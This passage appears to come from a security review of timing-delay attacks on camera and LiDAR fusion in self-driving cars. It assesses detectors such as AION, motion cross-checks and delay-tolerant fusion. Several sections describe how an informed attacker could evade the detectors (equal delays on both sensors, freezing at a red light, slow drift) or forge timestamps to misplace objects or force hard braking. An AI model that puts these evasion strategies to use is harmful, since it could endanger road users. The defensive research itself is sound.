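AION fails if an attacker delays both sensors in the same way. When both streams are frozen, its AUROC is 0.1274 on KITTI and 0.0983 on nuScenes. When both are reversed, it is about 0.5. The paper's headline figure for attacks on both sensors, 0.9195, excludes these two patterns. The average over all seven patterns is 0.75.

The other five patterns are detectable partly because the researchers gave the camera and the LiDAR different delays. For example, they varied the drift rate by up to 30 percent and the length of each burst by up to two frames. They also let the two attacks start at different times. This is realistic for faults that arise separately in each sensor, but an attacker who controls both streams has no reason to make the delays differ.

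An AUROC of 0.5 means that AION's scores do not distinguish attacked windows from normal ones. This can happen when the streams are reversed, because each image still arrives with the scan from the same moment and still differs from the scans of other moments. The matrix therefore looks like the aligned example above, with high values on the diagonal and low values elsewhere.

A score of 0.1274 means that AION gave the frozen window a lower anomaly score than the normal one in 87 percent of comparisons. Shahriar and colleagues explain that identical delays preserve the similarity on the diagonal. That accounts for a score of about 0.5, but not for one far below it.

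The likely reason lies in the path algorithm. When both streams freeze, all the images are the same, all the scans are the same, and every cell of the matrix is close to 1:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm as printed does not penalize extra steps. A path that goes right, down, right and down passes through five cells instead of three and collects a reward of 5, so the anomaly score is 3 − 5 = −2, which is below the score of 0 for perfectly aligned driving. Reversed streams do not gain this extra reward because their off-diagonal cells stay low, which is consistent with their score of about 0.5.

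The same flaw would weaken the detection of ordinary delays. If neighbouring frames have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the best path scores 4 in the aligned example and 3.5 in the late-camera example, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.5. A version of DTW that penalised detours might therefore improve AION's results in general.

A stationary scene also produces unusually low scores. When a car waits at a red light and nothing around it moves, each image is nearly identical to the last, and so is each scan, so every cell of the matrix is again close to 1. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that AION cannot tell this apart from a freeze of both sensors. An alarm for low scores would go off at many red lights. Without one, an attacker could freeze both streams while the car waits, and the software would receive no data showing a pedestrian who then steps into the road.

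Software could also detect a literal freeze by comparing each scan with the previous one. Real sensors are noisy, so two scans are never identical, even of a motionless street. An exact copy would therefore reveal the attack at once, and the attacker could avoid this only by altering the data.

A fixed offset shared by both streams is harder to detect. If both are always 300 ms late, the detector receives the same sequence of images and scans as it would without the attack, only 300 ms later, so it produces the same scores. Apart from a possible jump when the delay starts or stops, no detector that uses only these images and scans can find the attack.

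This blind spot matters because the attacker in Shahriar and colleagues' threat model could delay both streams in this way. Delaying both by one frame harmed BEVFusion more than delaying either sensor alone by one frame.

### The one-class SVM detector

The DejaVu paper includes another detector from the same group. It also uses a shared encoder and a 3 by 3 similarity matrix, but replaces the path search with a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. The SVM takes the nine matrix values, arranged in a row, as input. Shahriar and colleagues trained it on the first half of the attack-free test data and tested it on the second half, after inserting attacks on both sensors into that half.

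| Attack on both sensors | SVM, KITTI | SVM, nuScenes | AION, KITTI | AION, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant" | 0.9678 | 0.9853 | 0.1274 | 0.0983 |
| "Random" | 0.9177 | 0.8812 | 0.9092 | 0.9394 |

The SVM appears to succeed where AION fails, possibly because the two use the matrix differently. AION reduces it to a single reward, and more similarity always makes the scene look more normal. An SVM can learn that normal driving has low values off the diagonal, so it could flag a matrix full of ones. But it would then probably flag stops at red lights as well.

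But the two papers probably did not use the same attack. The DejaVu paper defines a constant delay as a fixed offset, but its discussion of the SVM refers to "prolonged freezing of timestamps". For the attack method, it refers to the clock experiment, in which the camera's and the LiDAR's computers recovered at different times. It also attributes the good result to a persistent drop in the similarity between camera and LiDAR. Freezing both sensors equally causes no such drop, so the two streams were most likely misaligned with each other, a case that AION usually detects too.

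The random attacks also differ. In the DejaVu paper, the clock errors go forwards and backwards, whereas in the AION paper, the attacker replaces each frame with one chosen from the last ten. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the SVM does worse on random attacks because the errors sometimes briefly cancel out, leaving matrices that look like ordinary jitter. Running both detectors on the same delayed recordings would show whether the SVM makes up for AION's weakness.

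### An attacker who knows about the detector

Neither paper tested its detector against an attacker who knew about it. The delays in both papers follow fixed patterns that do not respond to the anomaly score. An informed attacker could delay both sensors equally, or begin while the car is stationary. An attacker who controls only one sensor could keep the delay to a single frame, which is hardest to detect because neighbouring frames are so similar. An attacker could also increase the delay so slowly that each window looks almost aligned.

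Shahriar and colleagues warn that learned detectors may fail against adaptive attacks and in driving conditions missing from their training data. Splitting one dataset into halves does not test how a detector handles unfamiliar driving conditions, because both halves come from the same sensors and similar roads. No independent group appears to have tested AION so far, although Shahriar and colleagues have published its code.

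Research on compromised LiDARs gives another reason not to rely on such detectors alone. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), which studies malicious software inside the sensor, treats checks between sensors as a secondary measure that may catch some manipulations. It recommends secure start-up and signed firmware first, then ways for other computers to verify what code the LiDAR is running. These measures would also make it harder for an attacker to falsify timestamps in the LiDAR itself.

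### Checks against the vehicle's own motion

An independent record of the vehicle's motion can reveal a delay of both sensors. Wheel sensors measure the vehicle's speed, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures its acceleration and rotation. Software can compare these measurements with the motion it estimates from how far the surroundings shift between consecutive LiDAR scans. Shahriar and colleagues propose using independent motion data as a remedy for AION's failures in both papers, but they did not build or test this comparison.

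| Both sensors | Match between camera and LiDAR | Comparison with wheel speed and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | perfect | the scans show no motion while the wheels turn |
| Reversed | perfect | the scans show the vehicle driving backwards |
| Fixed offset | perfect | the scans show every change of motion too late |

Frozen and reversed streams should be easy to detect in a moving vehicle, but a fixed offset can be detected only when the motion changes. For example, a car taking a bend of 20 m radius at 30 km/h turns at about 24 degrees per second. If it takes one second to reach that rate, scans that are 100 ms old give a rate that is 2.4 degrees per second too low while the rate is rising. Software could estimate the delay by shifting one motion record against the other until they fit best. On a straight road at constant speed, the two records agree for any delay, so the offset can't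 be detected until the next bend or change of speed.

Motion data cannot reveal frozen scans while the car is stopped, such as at a red light, because the wheel sensors and the IMU measure no motion and frozen scans show none either. An attacker who can delay the motion data by the same amount as the camera and LiDAR data also defeats the comparison, although this may require access to another part of the vehicle's network.

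The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several existing checks that compare an IMU with other sensors, but they are meant to find false inertial data. It also describes DeepPOSE, which reconstructs a vehicle's speed and path and looks for implausible motion. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that test whether trajectories are smooth and physically possible. Like PercepGuard, these tests would probably miss a steady delay unless they compared the path with a second record from the same time.

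Zhang and colleagues list defences in which several vehicles compare their LiDAR data or positions to find disagreements. If a nearby car reports an oncoming truck 5 m closer than the vehicle's own sensors do, the difference would expose a delay that affects all of those sensors. The vehicles need synchronised clocks and trustworthy messages to make this comparison, and attacks such as CP-FREEZER already exploit messages between vehicles.

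## Making fusion tolerate delay

After an alarm, the vehicle has to keep driving with a late scan, a corrected scan or no scan. Researchers have measured how well a detector performs in each of these cases, but almost always with delays where the timestamp correctly shows how old the data is.

### Correcting for the vehicle's own motion

Fan and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Zoox, write ego-motion compensation for a single LiDAR point as

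*X*<sub>C</sub> = *H*<sub>C←i</sub> · *X*<sub>i</sub>.

Here *X*<sub>i</sub> is the point's position relative to the vehicle when the laser measured it, and *X*<sub>C</sub> is its position relative to the vehicle when the camera took the image. *H*<sub>C←i</sub> is a rotation and a shift that undo the vehicle's movement between the two times. The software uses the timestamps to determine which stretch of movement to undo.

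Suppose the vehicle drives straight ahead at 10 m/s and the scan is 100 ms old. The vehicle isn't rotating, so the transform subtracts 1 m from every forward distance. Three cars are now 20 m ahead. One is parked, one is approaching at 10 m/s, and one is driving ahead at the vehicle's speed.

| Distance according to | Parked car | Oncoming car | Car keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old scan | 21 m | 22 m | 20 m |
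| the scan after ego-motion compensation | 20 m | 21 m | 19 m |
| the scan after correction for both motions | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |

Compensation places the parked car correctly but removes only half of the error for the oncoming car. It also creates a 1 m error for the car ahead, which was previously placed correctly. To place moving cars correctly, the software must also estimate each car's own velocity and multiply it by the age of the scan.

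*AsyncBEV* measured this difference on nuScenes with the detector CMT, counting objects slower than 0.2 m/s as static. When the scan was half a second late, CMT's mAP for static objects fell from 61.0 to 22.8, and compensation raised it back to 58.6. For moving objects, mAP fell from 36.8 to 9.0, and compensation raised it only to 11.9.

A late image is harder to correct, because how far each pixel should move depends on the object's distance, which the image does not record. Fan and colleagues instead move the LiDAR points to the time of the image, whichever sensor is late. This aligns the two sensors, but if the image is 100 ms old, the aligned scene is also 100 ms old. In training they also move the labelled boxes to the image's time, so the model learns to detect objects where they were at that moment. Downstream software would have to bring those detections up to the present.

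### Predicting how other objects have moved

Methods for estimating the missing motion come from research on vehicles that share sensor data by radio, where delays are routine. According to *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026), *SyncNet* estimates another vehicle's current features from its earlier ones. *CoBEVFlow* matches the objects that different vehicles detect and calculates their movement from the matches. Among later systems, *DATA* (2025) multiplies a velocity field by the delay, and *Sparse2comm* (2026) estimates motion from a vehicle's four most recent feature maps. *CoAnchor* (2026) assumes constant velocity, which may be inadequate for longer delays or irregular movement, according to its conclusion.

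*AsyncBEV* applies the approach to the camera and LiDAR of a single vehicle. It adds a small network to an existing detector, which works in four steps:

1. The detector converts both sensors' data into feature maps of the scene from above.
2. The added network predicts a velocity for each cell of the map.
3. It multiplies each velocity by the time offset between the sensors, which it takes as known.
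4. It moves the late sensor's features by that distance and by the vehicle's own motion, and the detector then fuses them with the current ones.

During training, the LiDAR delay varied at random between zero and half a second. The table lists CMT's mAP on nuScenes with this network and with several alternatives.

| Method | All objects, scan on time | All objects, 0.25 s late | All objects, 0.5 s late | Moving objects, 0.5 s late |
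|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 9.0 |
| Ego-motion compensation | 70.3 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 11.9 |
| Retraining on late scans | 68.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 30.0 |
| Time offset as an extra input, after Fan and colleagues | 67.9 | 66.8 | 61.3 | 27.1 |
| *AsyncBEV* | 69.8 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 32.3 |
| Camera only | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 14.7 |

With the added network, CMT kept about 94 percent of its score when the scan was half a second late. The second detector, UniBEV, improved from 22.2 to 57.1 with the network, and to 48.2 with ego-motion compensation alone. The network slowed CMT only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.3 frames per second on a data-centre graphics card.

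The results also show that short delays affect newer detectors. CMT with the added network had a higher nuScenes detection score with scans 500 ms old than unmodified CMT had with scans 50 ms old.

The network learns the velocities almost entirely from the late sensor. In a test with UniBEV, adding the current camera features raised the mAP for moving objects only from 26.0 to 26.6. The LiDAR features probably already contain motion, because such detectors usually merge several recent scans into one point cloud, in which a moving car leaves a trail. The network therefore estimates how fast things move but not how late the scan is.

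*Timealign* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that estimates whether a LiDAR scan is current. The network predicts the current LiDAR features from the three previous scans, compares both the prediction and the scan that arrived with the camera features, and learns from this comparison how to shift and combine the two. It is built on GraphBEV, a detector designed to tolerate spatial misalignment between sensors. That tolerance did not protect GraphBEV against a late scan, probably because a mounting error shifts the whole scene consistently, while a delay shifts each moving object differently.

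With the scan one frame late, the method raised average precision from 0.595 to 0.656 for cars, from 0.613 to 0.759 for pedestrians and from 0.306 to 0.769 for buses. GraphBEV scored 0.823, 0.858 and 0.980 without any delay. When the scan was on time, the method scored lower than GraphBEV, at 0.789 for cars and 0.927 for buses. Song and colleagues used a small test subset of nuScenes, so the large gain for buses may depend on a few vehicles.

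### Training on late data

Fan and colleagues changed the training data instead of adding a network. They examined a 30-minute log from a Zoox vehicle on a busy route and found that the camera or the LiDAR was sometimes one frame (100 ms) late. They then added examples with mismatched images to the training set, about one for every 80 normal examples. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on Zoox's own data.

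| Training | Camera input | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched data only | on time | 32.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| Matched data only | 100 ms late | 14.1 | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| With some late data | 100 ms late | 32.1 | 52.1 | 26.8 |
| Matched data only | none | 30.9 | 52.9 | 30.1 |

Both models received the time offset of every LiDAR and radar point as an input, but the one trained only on matched data still failed. The offset is of little use to a model that hasn't been trained on late data. However, when late examples reached about 20 percent of the training data, performance declined on both matched and late data.

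The last row of the table makes the result less impressive, because ignoring the camera worked about as well as using late images after the special training, and much better than using them without it. A late image also seemed worse than none in the KITTI tracking results. Fan and colleagues report that losing the LiDAR did far more damage, but they do not give scores for late LiDAR data. *AsyncBEV* fills part of that gap with a separate test, in which the same idea raised CMT's mAP from 24.8 to 61.3 with scans half a second late.

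### When the timestamp is false

Finkenzeller and colleagues observe that published remedies for misalignment assume nobody is interfering. The assumption matters most for methods that get the delay from the timestamp. Even if such a method knows every velocity perfectly, it moves an object by the wrong distance when the timestamp is wrong. For an object straight ahead, the remaining error is

position error = relative speed × timestamp error,

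where the timestamp error is positive if the timestamp is later than the capture time. The true age of the scan no longer appears in the formula. If the timestamp is honest, the error is zero however old the scan is. If a scan is 100 ms old but its timestamp says it is current, the software makes no correction, and a car approaching at a relative speed of 20 m/s appears 2 m too far away, just as it would without any compensation.

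Compensation also gives an attacker a new way to misplace objects. Suppose the fusion software always takes the newest scan, as *AsyncBEV* assumes, and the attacker makes a fresh scan's timestamp 100 ms too early. The scan correctly places the oncoming car at 20 m, but compensation treats the scan as 100 ms old and moves the car to 18 m, which could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

One version of *AsyncBEV* leaves the original detector unchanged and trains only the added network. It multiplies velocity by the time offset, so the correction is zero when the offset is zero, and the detector loses no accuracy on matched data in normal driving. But an attacker who delays a scan by half a second and labels it as current would turn off the correction, and CMT's mAP should return to 24.8.

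| Method | How it gets the delay | Longest delay tested | Tested against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-motion compensation | timestamp | 500 ms | no |
| *AsyncBEV* | timestamp | 500 ms | no |
| Fan and colleagues | timestamp | 100 ms by Fan and colleagues, 500 ms in the CMT test | no |
| CMT retrained on late scans | content | 500 ms | no |
| Song and colleagues | mostly content | one LiDAR frame | no |

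The *AsyncBEV* tests included CMT retrained on late scans only as a baseline, but it may be their most interesting entry for security. As described, the retrained detector receives neither the time offset nor a correction for the vehicle's motion, so a false timestamp would not change its input. Its mAP of 63.0 with scans half a second late should therefore hold even if the timestamp is false. The detector must be using the late scan, because the camera alone reaches only 38.3. Perhaps it learned to recognise the delay from the mismatch between the image and the scan.

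The approach works better for some detectors than for others. Retraining lowered UniBEV's mAP on matched data from 62.0 to 53.6. With scans half a second late, the retrained model reached 45.9, slightly less than with ego-motion compensation. An attacker could also choose a delay longer than any in the training data.

Song and colleagues' method has a different weakness. Their simulation replaces only the newest scan with an older one and leaves the history intact. In a steady attack, the entire history would be one frame late, so the network would predict the features of the previous moment instead of the current one. The comparison with the camera might still correct part of the error, but their results do not show how much.

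*Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) explicitly infers the delay in data shared between vehicles. Each vehicle keeps a short history of the distances between the objects it detects. When a message arrives from another vehicle, the software searches this history for the moment that best fits the message. Suppose the message puts a cyclist 8 m from a parked van, and the receiving vehicle measured 8 m between them 300 ms ago and 6 m now. The message is then about 300 ms old, regardless of its timestamp. If no moment fits, the software discards the message.

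Lei and colleagues name malicious attacks as one of their motives. Other recent work on collaborative perception still depends on timestamps. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) calculates a feature's age by subtracting its capture timestamp from the current time. *Spatiotemporal Feature Alignment and Weighted Fusion in Collaborative Perception* (2026) first estimates the difference between the vehicles' clocks, but it relies on an exchange of timestamps that an attacker may be able to delay.

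A single vehicle could estimate the delay between its camera and LiDAR in a similar way and give the result to *AsyncBEV* in place of the timestamp. *SST-Calib* (2022) already estimates the time offset between a camera and a LiDAR from their data, as part of calibration. Calibration usually looks for one fixed offset, but an attacker can change the delay from one scan to the next. As with AION, comparing the two sensors also can't reveal a delay that affects both equally.

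Control theory offers methods designed to withstand attacks. *Secure Filtering against Spatio-Temporal False Data Attacks under Asynchronous Sampling* (2024) treats a correct measurement with a false timestamp as a false measurement at the stated time, then combines estimates from several sensors, assuming that only a limited number are compromised. Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend a related method by Chen and colleagues, which represents each capture time as a range of likely times and searches for overlap between the sensors' ranges. Neither method is a camera and LiDAR detector.

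### Responding to an alarm

If the vehicle knows which sensor is late, it can ignore that sensor. In the *AsyncBEV* tests, using the camera alone worked better than fusing it with uncorrected LiDAR scans that were half a second old. Ego-motion compensation worked better still overall, but for moving objects it scored 11.9, while the camera alone scored 14.7. Ignoring late cameras made almost no difference, since CMT scored 61.7 with LiDAR alone and 61.2 with images half a second old.

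Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a threshold, for example 150 ms, and dropping the sensor beyond it. This is sensible for accidental delays, but an attacker could exploit it by making fresh LiDAR scans appear 200 ms old, causing the vehicle to discard its best source of distance information. On nuScenes, losing LiDAR would reduce CMT's mAP from 70.3 to 38.3.

The vehicle could also wait for the late data, but Fan and colleagues point out that skipping a frame delays the rest of the driving software and becomes impractical if a sensor stays late for long. *AdaFlowLite* (2026) found that when limited bandwidth made LiDAR data arrive 40 ms after the images, accuracy fell steadily as the system left out more of the scans instead of waiting for them.

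Shahriar and colleagues propose that the fusion software correct for delays, give less weight to doubtful inputs and calculate a confidence score. If confidence is low, the vehicle would slow down, leave more space or lower its level of autonomy. They did not build or test these responses.

Slowing down reduces only the part of the error that comes from the vehicle's own motion. With a 100 ms delay, slowing from 10 to 5 m/s cuts the shift of a parked car from 1 m to 0.5 m. For a car approaching at 10 m/s, the shift falls only from 2 m to 1.5 m, and it is still 1 m if the vehicle stops. Extra space allows for late braking. At 50 km/h, a vehicle that reacts half a second late travels another 7 m before it starts to brake, so it needs at least that much more space.

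Lowering autonomy means a person takes over, possibly from a distance. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) proposes a teleoperation system in which the operator receives live video while a nearby server fuses camera and LiDAR features to assist with perception. The LiDAR features can arrive late, so the server uses transmission timestamps to correct them for the vehicle's motion. An attacker who can falsify those timestamps could therefore also corrupt the assistance the operator receives.

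An attacker may want to cause an alarm instead of avoiding one. If every alarm makes the vehicle brake hard, a crude delay is enough to stop it in traffic, where the car behind may hit it. The attacker would not need to know how the detector works or create a convincing false scene. *SafeCoop* (2025) warns that delaying or replaying genuine messages between vehicles can similarly trigger sudden braking or inappropriate lane changes.

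How much an attacker gains by triggering the alarm depends on the access they already have. Someone who controls a switch on the LiDAR's network path can block the scans, so the vehicle needs a safe response to missing LiDAR data anyway, and the alarm gives that attacker little extra power. It gives more to someone who can disturb a clock but cannot block messages. A brief alarm would justify slowing down and leaving more space, but a stop would make sense only if the problem persists or another sensor confirms it. A gradual response would also limit the harm from ordinary false alarms, but it would give a real attack more time to work.
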